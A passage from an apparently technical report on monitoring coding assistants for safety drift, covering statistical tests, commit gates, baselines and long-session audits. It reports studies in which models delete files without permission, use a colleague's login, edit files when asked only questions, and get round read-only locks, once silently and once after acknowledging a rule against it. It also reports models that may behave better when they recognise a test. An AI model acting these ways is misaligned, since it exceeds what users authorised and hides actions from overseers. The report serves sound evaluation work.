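The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change that a test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. Its formula follows from the standard error, *SE*, which measures how far a measured difference typically falls from the true one. A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true drift were exactly that large, the test would miss it half the time, since the measurement is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. For 80% of measurements to pass the line, the true drift has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

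$$\delta_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\times SE = 2.8 \times SE$$

The same formula explains why four breaches in 100 probes were such weak evidence about the file-deletion rule. With 100 independent probes per version and breach rates of 2% and 6%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 percentage points, and the minimum detectable drift is about 7.7 points. The real change was 4 points, so the team would need about 370 probes per version to detect it 80% of the time.

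Kaplan reports the minimum detectable drift for two representative comparisons under each of three conditions. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Self-interest (30 questions) | Accepting oversight (30 questions) | Harmful requests (35 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
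| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

A yes-or-no result varies least when nearly all the answers are the same, so the same self-interest questions give quite different precision across models and settings. Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and operators can turn this off, while Llama has no such phase. Qwen gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time with reasoning on and about 85% with it off, compared with 63% for Llama. To find a 5-point change under the noisier conditions, Kaplan would have needed between 50 and 140 questions instead of 30. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable drift requires four times as many questions.

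The harmful-request set is the weakest at detecting real changes, although it most resembles an ordinary safety benchmark. If a model went from refusing 90% of harmful requests to refusing 80%, it would comply with twice as many, and this test would usually miss the change.

A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that nothing changed. Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. In one comparison, the measured drift was −1.2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9. The bound is 2.9 points, so a team that cares only about changes of 5 points or more could reasonably call the two versions equivalent. In another comparison, the drift was −4.7 points, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3. This result isn't significant either, but the score could still have fallen by 9 points, so the team should run more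 questions before it approves the new version. Kaplan chose the 5-point reference after taking the measurements. A team that monitors an assistant should write its own limit into the contract before measuring, so that the results can't influence the choice.

### Drift that appears only with reasoning off

An instrument that reads zero when nothing has changed might be insensitive, so Kaplan also needed changes of known strength, which he produced by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples). He used 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one, and varied the share of harmful answers from 0% to 100% while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. He compared each version with the one trained only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can weaken a model even when the data is harmless. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests,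 for example, fell 19 points after training on only correct medical advice.

None of the self-interest questions were about medicine. The table shows how Qwen's share of aligned answers to these questions changed, in percentage points, and how often the same versions gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
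|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

The version trained on 75% harmful answers looked the same as the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but it gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often when reasoning was off. Llama, which cannot reason before answering, fell by 19 points when trained on the same share of harmful answers.

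Very little reasoning was needed to suppress the drift. In a separate experiment, Kaplan capped the reasoning at 256 tokens, often cutting it off before it finished, and the drift at the 75% dose fell from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with a string of dots also seemed to reduce the drift, though by less, and Kaplan treats that result as exploratory. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so the fine-tuning mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning allows the model's original safety training to influence the answer again. Reasoning also pushes every version towards a perfect score, which leaves less room for differences, but this cannot account for a gap of 30 points.

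The figure of about 1 point depends partly on how Kaplan handled unfinished answers. When Qwen used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, he discarded the attempt and asked again. When he instead stopped the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, he measured a drift of about 4 points at the same dose. Drift may be larger when the model reasons longest, and the retries would have removed those attempts.

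The reasoning setting, token limit and retry rule are part of the measurement, so a team should record them with every result. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, and this routine change could make an assistant much less safe even if it passed every test with reasoning on. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to commercial assistants. Kaplan tested two open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and used a single training run for most doses. He induced the drift deliberately and did not test any provider's update. He also asked a chat model what it would do, and a coding assistant that gives the right answer about deleting files may still delete them. The instrument cannot find drift in a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it. The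 experiment still shows that a large change in behaviour can remain hidden under one ordinary setting, since one example is enough to establish that.

### Changes that disappear in an average

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader set of questions covering seven kinds of behaviour, including honesty about errors and resistance to flattery. The overall score of the model trained entirely on harmful advice fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise. But self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the second result was borderline. If seven behaviours count equally, a 14-point fall in one lowers the average by only 2 points.

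Testing each behaviour separately makes false alarms more likely. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%, and a team that tests every commit runs that risk each time. Part of the largest measured change is also likely to be luck. Kaplan wrote new questions for the two behaviours that had moved most and measured them again. The fall in self-interest was then 12 points instead of 18. A monitoring team can likewise run new probes for a clause that triggers an alarm before it reverts anything.

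### When the test finds no breaches

Paired comparisons work well for behaviour that is fairly common. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% would require about 4,000 independent answers from each version. For rarer failures, such as deleting an entire project, the team will often see none during a test and can only work out how high the true rate might be.

If the true breach rate is *p* and the probes are independent, the chance of seeing no breaches in *n* probes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

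$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Bounding the failure rate at 0.1% therefore takes 3,000 probes with no failures, and even 0.1% may be too high for a serious failure. At that rate, an assistant that meets 10,000 situations a week in which it could delete a project might delete ten projects a week.

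The formula holds only if the probes are independent and the judge catches every breach. Three thousand answers to paraphrases of 30 questions would not be enough, because they would not be independent. If the paraphrases tripled the variance, as in Kaplan's worst case, those answers would be worth roughly 1,000 independent ones, and the bound would rise to about 0.3%. If the judge recognised only 77% of breaches, the team would need about 3,900 clean probes to claim a bound of 0.1%.

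Requiring zero breaches would also fail many assistants that meet the 0.1% standard. An assistant with a true rate of 0.05% would produce at least one breach in 3,000 probes about 78% of the time. The team could use a larger test that allows one breach. With exactly one breach in *n* probes, the upper limit is about 4.7/*n*, so the team would need about 4,700 probes to support a claim of 0.1%.

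## Per-commit checks: testing each change to the assistant

Bounding the rate of a rare failure takes thousands of probes, and a team that changes its assistant several times a day can't run that many for each change. A per-commit check therefore tests only for a rise in the breach rate large enough to justify stopping the change before it reaches users, and it uses as few probes as possible.

### From a commit to a decision

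Suppose users complain that the coding assistant asks too many questions. A developer adds a line to the system prompt telling it to work independently and avoid unnecessary questions. Committing the edit starts the check.

The testing software first records the prompt, tools, settings, model identifier and time. It then selects probes, which for clause R01 are the small projects that make deletion tempting. It runs the new version on each probe in a sandbox, several times if necessary, and the judge marks whether each run breached the clause. The software then compares the breach rate with the 2% baseline. Depending on the result, the team accepts the commit, blocks it or sends it to a person for review.

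Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, call this last step a compatibility gate. They propose it for teams that build on another company's model, so that these teams set their own conditions for an update instead of relying on the provider's release notes. Each type of risk has its own tests and threshold. In their example of an assistant that writes backend code, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, all structured output must be correctly formatted, and the security tests must find no violations. A new model that writes better database code but fails one security test would not pass. The team would then adapt the prompt, change the workflow or switch to a fallback, and test again.

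A gate can block only changes the team controls, such as its own edits or a move to a newer model, so the team still needs scheduled checks to catch silent changes.

Chishti and colleagues tried their method by hand on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, with 25 programming prompts and three to five runs of each. Database and login code stayed stable between models, but structured output varied. For example, Sonnet 4 answered one task in JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. A database function from Sonnet 4 also passed every test one day and failed one the next, which Chishti and colleagues take as a sign of a silent change. With so few runs, chance could explain it equally well. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition, so the trial supports testing each risk separately but gives little guidance on where to set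 the thresholds.

*AgentAssay* defines the possible decisions more precisely. The commit goes through only if every test passes, and one clear failure blocks it. A person decides if nothing fails but at least one result is inconclusive, or if the probes cover too little of what the assistant can do. Coverage might be too low, for example, if the commit adds a database tool that no probe leads the assistant to use.

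The reviewer then needs to know which runs to read. *RADE* measures drift as the share of requests whose outcome type differs between two versions, and it lists the requests that changed. The share alone can mislead because two runs of the *same* version also differ. If every probe has an independent 2% chance of a breach, those two runs will disagree on about 4% of probes (2 × 0.02 × 0.98). If the new version's rate is 6%, the old and new versions will disagree on about 8%. The team should therefore compare the measured share with the result of a null test rather than with zero.

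The measure also does not detect changes within an outcome type. An assistant that used to ask "May I delete notes.txt?" and now asks "Shall I continue?" still counts as having asked, so *RADE* recommends scoring the content separately. It also recommends testing each update on fresh requests as well as on the permanent set, because a developer who keeps editing the prompt until the same 100 probes pass may end up with an assistant that behaves well only on those probes.

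### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A fixed-size test sets the number of runs in advance. It needs about 240 runs to distinguish a 2% breach rate from a 6% rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the rise. This is fewer than the 370 per version in the earlier comparison because the test treats the 2% baseline as known, which the team has to justify by measuring it carefully once. With 2,000 independent runs, the baseline would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points.

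The answer is often obvious well before all 240 runs finish. If five of the first 20 end in unapproved deletions, the team doesn't need the other 220. But it can't keep checking an ordinary significance test and stop as soon as the result looks bad, because each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald set out in his 1947 book *Sequential Analysis*, allows a look after every run. It keeps a running score that compares how well the two candidate rates explain the results so far:

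$$\Lambda_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{\Pr(\text{result } i \mid \text{breach rate } 6\%)}{\Pr(\text{result } i \mid \text{breach rate } 2\%)}$$

A breach is three times as likely at 6% as at 2%, so it adds ln(0.06/0.02) ≈ 1.10. A clean run is slightly less likely at 6%, so it adds ln(0.94/0.98) ≈ −0.042. With *α* as the tolerated chance of a false alarm and *β* as the tolerated chance of a miss, the test has two stopping lines:

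$$\text{alarm at } \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \qquad\qquad \text{pass at } \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With both error rates at 5%, the lines are at 2.94 and −2.94. At the upper line, the results are 19 times as likely at a 6% breach rate as at 2%.

Three breaches in the first 11 runs would therefore block the commit, as would four in the first 38 or five in the first 66. A commit with no breaches would pass after 71 runs, and each breach would delay the pass by about 27 runs.

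The average length of the test is the average final score divided by the average change per run. If the true rate is 6%, the score rises by 0.06 × 1.10 − 0.94 × 0.042 ≈ 0.0267 per run. It finishes at the upper line 95% of the time and at the lower line 5% of the time, so its average final value is 0.9 × 2.94 ≈ 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0267 gives about 100 runs. If the true rate is still 2%, the score falls by about 0.0189 per run, and the test takes about 140 runs on average. These figures assume that the score stops exactly on a line. A breach can carry it well past the upper line, so a test that ends in an alarm will usually take somewhat longer.

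The sequential test therefore needs about 40% fewer runs when nothing has changed and nearly 60% fewer when the rate has tripled. It takes longest when the true rate lies between the two candidate rates. At a true rate of about 3.7%, the score has no tendency to rise or fall, and the test averages about 190 runs. Some tests will run past 240.

To prevent this, *AgentAssay* lets the team set a maximum number of runs. It recommends 30 for typical use, which it describes as adequate for finding drops of at least 15 percentage points in the pass rate. That cap would make the R01 test nearly useless. Thirty clean runs bring the score only to −1.25, so no commit could pass, and a commit that raised the breach rate to 6% would trigger an alarm only about 11% of the time. Every commit that didn't trigger an alarm would go to manual review. A team has to calculate the cap from the size of the change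 it wants to find.

### AgentAssay's measured savings

*AgentAssay* reports larger savings than this calculation. It compared several ways of testing across four models and three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and writing code). The sequential test used 22 runs per check instead of the fixed-size test's 100, which cut the average cost by about 78%, from $0.287 to $0.064.

But the assistants passed every run in this experiment, so the sequential test never had to deal with a mixture of passes and failures. An unbroken series of passes always reaches the line after the same number of runs, which explains why *AgentAssay* reports no variation around its average of 22. The experiment shows how quickly the method clears an assistant that never fails, and it contains no drop in the pass rate for the method to find. Experiments with deliberately introduced faults were still in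 preparation. (*AgentAssay*'s worked example also needs recalculating. For a 90% pass rate against 80%, it gives averages of 52 and 34 runs, but its formulas give about 54 in both cases.)

*AgentAssay* also tested behavioural fingerprinting, which summarises each run in 14 numbers describing features such as its tool use, length, errors and cost, then uses a statistical test to compare the summaries of two versions. According to *AgentAssay*, this method had 86% power to detect behavioural changes, compared with 0% for pass-or-fail testing. However, nobody had established that any of the changes were harmful. An assistant that writes longer answers has a different fingerprint, but it may be just as careful about deleting files. A changed fingerprint is therefore a reason to run more probes, but not enough to block a commit.

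The largest saving reported in *AgentAssay*, 100%, comes from judging stored runs instead of making new ones. According to the paper's analysis, stored runs cannot show whether a new version has become worse, because the new version did not produce them. But they can replace new runs of the baseline, which roughly halves the cost of comparing two versions.

The gate collects results with the sequential test and then applies an ordinary significance test to them, which brings back the problem of early stopping. A team that adopts this procedure should first change it so that the verdict comes from the sequential test.

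### Why the baseline must stay fixed

Suppose the team compares each commit with the one before it and allows the breach rate to rise by up to 3 percentage points. Every commit makes the assistant slightly worse, by 1 point:

| Version | True breach rate | Rise since previous version | Rise since fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2% | – | – |
| Commit 1 | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Commit 3 | 5% | 1 point | 3 points |
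| Commit 4 | 6% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Commit 10 | 12% | 1 point | 10 points |

Every commit is within the limit when the team compares it with its predecessor. After ten commits, the assistant deletes files without permission six times as often as it did at the start, and no alarm has sounded. Against the fixed baseline, the fourth commit exceeds the limit. (These are true rates. With measured rates, noise could bring the alarm forward or delay it.)

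If a team applies *RADE*'s measure only to consecutive versions, as its definition suggests, the team can miss a large total change since the first version because only a small share of requests changes at each update. The measure is just as easy to calculate against a fixed reference version.

A moving baseline can also enter a test less visibly, through the "warm start" that *AgentAssay* offers. The sequential test then begins with a score based on earlier results instead of at zero, so if the earlier version did well, the new one starts part of the way towards a pass. According to *AgentAssay*, this is safe as long as the two versions' pass rates differ by no more than half the change the test is looking for. For R01, half of that change is 2 points. A steady loss of 1 point per commit would meet this condition every time, yet each commit would benefit from the results of a slightly safer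 version.

The comparison with the previous version is still useful for finding the cause. In the table, the fixed baseline triggers an alarm at commit 4, but that commit contributed only a quarter of the rise, and reverting it would leave the breach rate at 5%. The team should rerun the earlier versions, including the original reference version, to find where the decline began. If the reference now breaches the rule more often too, the hosted model has probably changed, and the commits may not be the cause. For slow declines, a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small deviations over successive checks, can give an earlier warning.

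A baseline can't stay fixed forever. The provider may withdraw the reference model, or the team may decide to accept a higher breach rate in exchange for a much more useful assistant. A person should explicitly decide to change the baseline and record the old and new rates. The software should never change it automatically because the last commit passed.

### False alarms across many commits

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. A team that makes 20 commits a week and tests one clause each time can expect one false alarm a week on average, even if no commit makes the assistant worse. About 64% of weeks will have at least one. If the team tests ten clauses independently per commit, it can expect ten false alarms a week.

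*AgentAssay* uses the Holm–Bonferroni method to correct for the number of tests within a commit. The method sorts the tests by p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if nothing has changed. With ten clauses, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.5%, the next no more than about 0.56%, and so on, until one exceeds its limit. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole set at 5%. But the correction applies to each commit separately, so a team with 20 commits a week still gets about one false alarm a week.

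Even at one false alarm a week, most alarms could be false. Suppose two commits in every 100 raise the breach rate to 6%. On average, the check would catch 1.9 of them and also stop 4.9 of the 98 harmless commits. About seven in ten alarms would be false, and developers would soon get used to overriding them.

A stricter alarm line solves most of this problem. If the team lowers the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%, it can expect one false alarm every 20 weeks. The upper line of the sequential test moves from 2.94 to 5.94, while the lower line hardly moves. A harmless commit then needs about 160 runs on average instead of 140, and a harmful one needs about 205 instead of 100. Since nearly all commits are harmless, the total number of runs rises by only about an eighth. In the example above, nearly nine in ten alarms would be real.

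### Running fewer probes

The cost of 140 runs depends heavily on the assistant. In *AgentAssay*'s experiments, a simple task cost at most about a third of a cent per run, so 2,800 runs a week (140 for each of 20 commits) would cost less than $10. For complex tasks on leading models, *AgentAssay* estimates $5 to $15 per run, so checking a single clause would cost between $14,000 and $42,000 a week. At those prices, teams will look for probes to leave out.

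Past results are one guide to which probes to keep. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis assistant with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its main benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. They used 287 past runs to design shorter versions and another 287 later runs to test them, measuring how far each estimated score was from the full score:

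| Method | Share of questions run | Average error in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 38.5% | 1.79 points |
| Fixed subset, spread across levels of difficulty | 38.5% | 1.40 points |
| Adaptive selection, using the answers so far | 38.5% | 1.03 points |
| Random selection | 67.4% | 0.93 points |
| Reusing old verdicts for stable questions | 69.1% | 1.54 points |

She and Lin deployed the fixed subsets because they are simpler to operate and let developers compare versions on the same questions. A subset chosen for one assistant also worked fairly well on five others without adjustment.

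These errors are small for an overall score, but they can hide a regression on a single safety clause. Suppose 40 of the 519 questions test the deletion rule. If the breach rate on those 40 rises from 2% to 6%, the overall score falls by 0.3 points, well below the average error of any method at 38.5%. She and Lin did not measure how many regressions their methods would miss or how often a shorter test would change a release decision.

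Two of the methods are especially risky for safety clauses. Reusing old verdicts skips questions the assistant nearly always passes. In the version that ran 69.1% of the questions, a question qualified for reuse if at least 97% of its recent results were the same. A probe with a 2% breach rate would usually qualify, and the software would keep recording a pass even if the rate tripled. Adaptive selection picks questions whose results are hard to predict. In its simpler form, it chooses the question with the largest *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted chance of a pass. That value is 0.25 for a question the assistant passes half the time and about 0.02 for one it passes 98% of the time, so the safety probes would be chosen last.

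Another way to reduce testing is to run only the probes related to the change. In ordinary software, a tool can record which tests use a particular line of code and rerun those tests when the line changes. As She and Lin point out, a change to an assistant does not show which probes it affects. For example, the developer who told the assistant to avoid unnecessary questions was responding to complaints that it was annoying. Her edit doesn't mention files, but the deletion probes are the ones it is most likely to make the assistant fail.

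*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of a change by running a small sample of test cases first. It groups the cases by their behaviour and results on the old version. After a change, it runs a few cases from each group on the new version and extracts signals from the logs, such as how the assistant moved between exploring, editing and testing. It uses these signals to identify the groups that have probably become worse, so that the team can test those first. On software repair tasks, this found the affected groups sooner than testing in random order did. The study measured success at repairs, so it remains uncertain whether the signals would reveal a safety failure. A few cases are also unlikely to include any breach if the breach rate has risen only from 2% to 6%.

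Replaying recorded runs uses the fewest resources of any option, and for some commits it is also the best. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) record every point at which an assistant calls its model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. A developer can later replay the run, taking some of these steps from the record and running the others with new code. In one of their incidents, an assistant deleted a production file. The test sends the model's recorded deletion request to the current version of the deletion tool and passes only if the tool refuses. Destructive tools should run in a sandbox during such tests.

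Chawla and Koul built six incidents of this kind. In all six, the test failed on the unprotected code and passed on both the corrected code and harmless edits. They then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, and the tests detected 51 of them. Of the rest, 110 made no difference to the recorded case, and 31 affected only details the tests were designed to ignore. None of the undetected changes allowed the recorded unsafe action. A comparison test that took every step from the record detected none of the 192, because it never ran the altered tool.

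That result also explains why replay fails when a commit edits the prompt. The test uses the old model's recorded response to the old prompt, so it passes whatever the edit has done. To see the edit's effect, the team has to run the model live, which again requires repeated runs. Each recording also covers only one situation. Chawla and Koul simulated the model in all six incidents, so they have shown that the mechanism works but not how often it would catch faults in a real project. Replay suits changes to the code around the model, such as a permission check in the deletion tool.

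A team can test whether a reduced check still works by deliberately damaging the assistant. *AgentAssay* describes several ways to do this, including removing an instruction from the prompt, removing a tool or substituting a weaker model. For example, the team could delete the sentence about asking permission and run a full test to confirm that breaches have become more common. If the reduced check still passes, the team has cut it too far.

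### When customisation weakens safety

Commits that make the assistant more useful are the least likely to raise suspicion. Companies adapt coding assistants to their own repositories by training them on local code, adding small sets of extra weights (LoRA adapters), tuning them to the organisation's preferences or changing the rules for using tools. *Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents* argues that this customisation can bring back unsafe behaviour that earlier safety training had suppressed, even when nobody intends harm and the assistant becomes no less useful.

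The argument depends on how the original developer made the assistant safe. Training may only have suppressed unsafe behaviour in a narrow range of circumstances, for example by teaching the assistant to refuse certain requests. The assistant would then still have the ability and tendency to behave unsafely, and a small update could bring that behaviour back. The alternative, which *Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents* calls representation shaping, is to change the model's internal workings so that safe behaviour survives a range of ordinary updates. A normal test before release can't easily distinguish the two, because both versions behave well before anyone customises them.

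This is an argument and a research proposal, with no measurements of how often the problem occurs. Kaplan's Llama model refused fewer harmful requests after training on correct medical advice, so harmless data can weaken a safety behaviour. That result doesn't establish how often a typical adapter for a coding assistant would have the same effect.

*Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents* proposes testing an assistant's safety, usefulness, tool use and how easily people can verify its work, before and after customisation, and reporting how much safety remains in each category. In a per-commit check, an adapter trained on the company's code should therefore trigger the full set of safety probes, even if its developer describes it as a change to coding style. The baseline should be the assistant before any customisation, because comparing the fifth adapter with the fourth would create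 a moving baseline again.

The way the team reports the result can also hide the loss. Suppose an adapter raises the share of programming tasks completed from 70% to 74%, but also raises the rate at which the assistant breaks the deletion rule from 2% to 6%. Compliance has fallen only from 98% to 94%, so the team could report that the assistant has retained 96% of its safety on this rule, even though the rate of unapproved deletions has tripled.

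## Per-round checks: behaviour over long sessions and accumulating work

Per-commit checks start each probe in a fresh session, so they miss failures that appear only in long sessions. A tester has to measure the assistant at several points in the same session to find these failures.

### Copying a session

Adding a probe to the live session would affect later measurements. If the tester asks the assistant to tidy a cluttered folder at round 20, for example, the request and its result are still in the context at round 40. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by copying the session's context at a chosen step, adding the probe to the copy, recording the response and discarding the copy.

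To test the deletion rule R01, a team might copy a session after rounds 1, 10, 40 and 80 and run the same 100 probes on copies from each point. Each copy also needs its own sandbox with the project's files as they stood at that round, because the assistant reads those files as well as the conversation. The breach rate at round *t* is

$$\hat p_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b(x_i;\, c_{1:t})$$

where *c*₁:ₜ is everything in the session up to round *t*. A plot of this rate against *t* shows whether behaviour changes and when. The probes are identical at every round, so harder requests can't explain a rise, and the team can compare rounds probe by probe to reduce noise.

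The plot also needs a control, because a model may behave differently after any long text, whatever the text contains. Ding and colleagues therefore run every probe a second time after meaningless filler with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns. For a breach rate, the effect of the session's content is

$$\Delta_t = \hat p_t^{\,\text{session}} - \hat p_t^{\,\text{filler}}$$

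Suppose the assistant breaks R01 in 2% of fresh sessions, 6% of sessions copied from round 80, and 5% of sessions that start with filler of the same length. Length then accounts for most of the rise from 2% to 6%, so the team should try shortening the context before it looks for anything harmful in the conversation.

Results from a hundred probes on copies of one session apply only to that session. If the user said "just get on with it" at round 12, every later copy contains the remark. A team should treat each session as one unit, as Kaplan did with all the paraphrases of a question, and spread its probes over many sessions.

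Tests of long tasks often score only the finished product, which can hide harmful steps along the way. An assistant might delete a folder without asking at round 30 and rebuild it at round 35, and the final project would pass every test. Probing only the last round doesn't show how the breach rate changed over the session. A rate of 6% at round 80 could follow a slow climb or a jump at round 3. Starting a new session every 40 rounds would help a good deal with a slow climb, but hardly at all with a jump that early.

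### Continuation audits

A request to tidy a folder looks odd in the middle of a debugging session, and a capable model may recognise it as a test. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, fit the test to the session. A language model picks a natural place to cut a recording of a real coding session. Another model, the auditor, then writes the user's next messages and the results of any commands, steering the work towards a chosen situation. The assistant under test has up to three exchanges in which to respond. A judge reads the whole transcript but scores only the assistant's actions after the cut.

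Lim and Neo combined 100 public sessions with three situations and three models, for a total of 900 audits. They looked for overeagerness, meaning actions beyond what the user asked for or would reasonably expect.

| Situation | What counted as a breach | Breach rate across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| The user's login fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1–6% |
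| The user asks only "how" and "why" questions | Creating, editing or deleting a file | 6–31% |
| The task requires a change to a read-only file | Getting round the protection | 87–94% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro used the colleague's login most often, Kimi K3 most often treated questions as instructions, and GPT-5.6 Terra most often got round the file protection. On a general ten-point scale of overeagerness, the three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, so a team that compared only those averages would have judged them nearly interchangeable.

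The very high breach rate for read-only files is ambiguous, because an assistant might reasonably take the error for a broken setting. But in one run, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified the lock as deliberate, removed it and never told the user. To settle the question, Lim and Neo repeated the 100 audits with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. The breach rate fell to zero for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 audits, and in one of them it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way round it. Adding the rule changed the test from mostly a measure of how these models interpret an error message to a measure of whether they obey an instruction.

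The audits were realistic by the available measures. When a judge model compared transcripts with other real sessions, it picked the audits as the more realistic 42% of the time and the sessions they came from 43% of the time. Audits invented from scratch managed only 29%. The models voiced uncertainty about whether they were being tested in 5 of the 900 audits, compared with 1 of 100 ordinary sessions. (A model can of course suspect a test without writing it down.)

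The question-only figures depend on whether edits to comments and documentation count as breaches. A person who reviewed ten of those audits disagreed with the judge on three, each time because the assistant had edited only comments or documentation. The written criterion counted any edit, so Lim and Neo kept the judge's verdicts. About 55% of the recorded breaches would still count if such edits were excluded, after weighting for how the sample was drawn.

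Several features limit what the audits can show about long sessions. The sessions had a median of only eight turns, and Lim and Neo cut each one once per situation, at whatever point suited the story. The results therefore describe behaviour partway through realistic work but don't show how it changes over a session. All the recorded work came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and none of the tested models was a Claude model, so each was continuing another model's work. In some of the login audits, the assistant never came across the colleague's credentials, so 1–6% is an underestimate for assistants that do. A team could turn the method into a per-round check by resuming each session at rounds fixed in advance and creating the same situation every time.

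### Changes in manner and broken output formats

Ding and colleagues measured the same behaviour at many points, though most of their probes concern manner more than safety. They studied persona drift, a change in how an assistant talks about itself. In a fresh session, a model asked for its favourite programming language usually answers that it has no preferences. After hours of coding, the same model may answer "Python" and explain why. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (fully drifted) to 3 (the standard assistant manner), and drift was the difference between the scores after filler and after a real session.

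Of 23 models tested at up to 12 points in one Claude Code session of 1,242 user turns, 17 shifted by at least 0.3 points. The change came early, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifting by 0.68 points after a single step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hadn't shifted at step 5 but had shifted by the same amount at step 25. Claude Opus 4.1 showed no clear shift in 1,500 steps.

The same pattern appeared across all 57 sessions in the collection, which came from 29 donors and two coding tools. Claude Sonnet 5 had already shifted at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through. The shift was about 0.04 points smaller in the last third of a session than in the first, and no session showed a steady rise. Text from an unrelated coding session, or from the same session in shuffled order, produced about as large a shift as the real history. The model was evidently reacting to the presence of coding work in general,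 so there was little reason to expect the effect to grow as more work accumulated.

The size of the shift is much less certain than its timing. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average was 0.17 points with the main judge, but judges from five model families gave averages from −0.12 to 0.17, with a combined estimate of only 0.04. The judges' scores were consistent in showing that some models shifted more than others, and an open model, Qwen3-32B, shifted in all 57 sessions. Small samples also gave misleading results at first. With five answers per condition, DeepSeek V3 appeared to have moved a full point in the opposite direction, but a repeat with 125 per condition reversed the sign.

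Expressing a fondness for Python is harmless, but the output-contract tests are closer to a requirement that a team might monitor, because a program can check the results. Ding and colleagues asked models for one command on a single line, with no introduction or formatting marks. For four Claude models, compliance was between 18 and 53 percentage points lower after a real session than after filler. Models from other companies mostly kept to the format, but several wrote replies at least ten times as long after a real session as after filler.

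Persona scores predicted these failures poorly. Opus 4.1 had no measurable persona drift, yet its compliance fell by about 18 points, so a team that cares about output format should test it directly. The wording of the rule also mattered. The long session had no effect when Sonnet 4.6 had to return an exact word or an exact piece of structured data.

Newer models did better. Claude Sonnet 5 passed all 900 tests on an easy set of formats, so Ding and colleagues wrote four harder ones, which it passed 82% of the time both late in a session and 100 messages later. The average stayed the same because compliance with one format, a short YAML settings file, fell from 75% to 47% while compliance with the other three rose. Each figure comes from only 20 sessions, so the test needs repeating before anyone treats the fall as a trend. The test also had no filler control, so some of the failures may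 have been unrelated to the session.

A brief exchange just before the probe restored much of the lost compliance. A reminder that the model was an AI assistant, with an example of a correctly formatted reply, raised compliance from 82% to 95%. But a short exchange about converting units, unrelated to the assistant's persona, raised it to 97%. Both effects had largely faded 100 messages later. A probe that opens with "Remember to follow your instructions" may therefore restore the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

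### Going beyond what the task authorises

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies breaches with more direct consequences. In one example, a user asks an assistant to draft a follow-up email. The assistant already has a contact record with enough information, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the email. No attacker is involved, and the extra access just looks useful. Cao and colleagues call this authorization drift. They use "drift" to mean departure from what the user authorised, not change from an earlier baseline, so their figures are ordinary breach rates.

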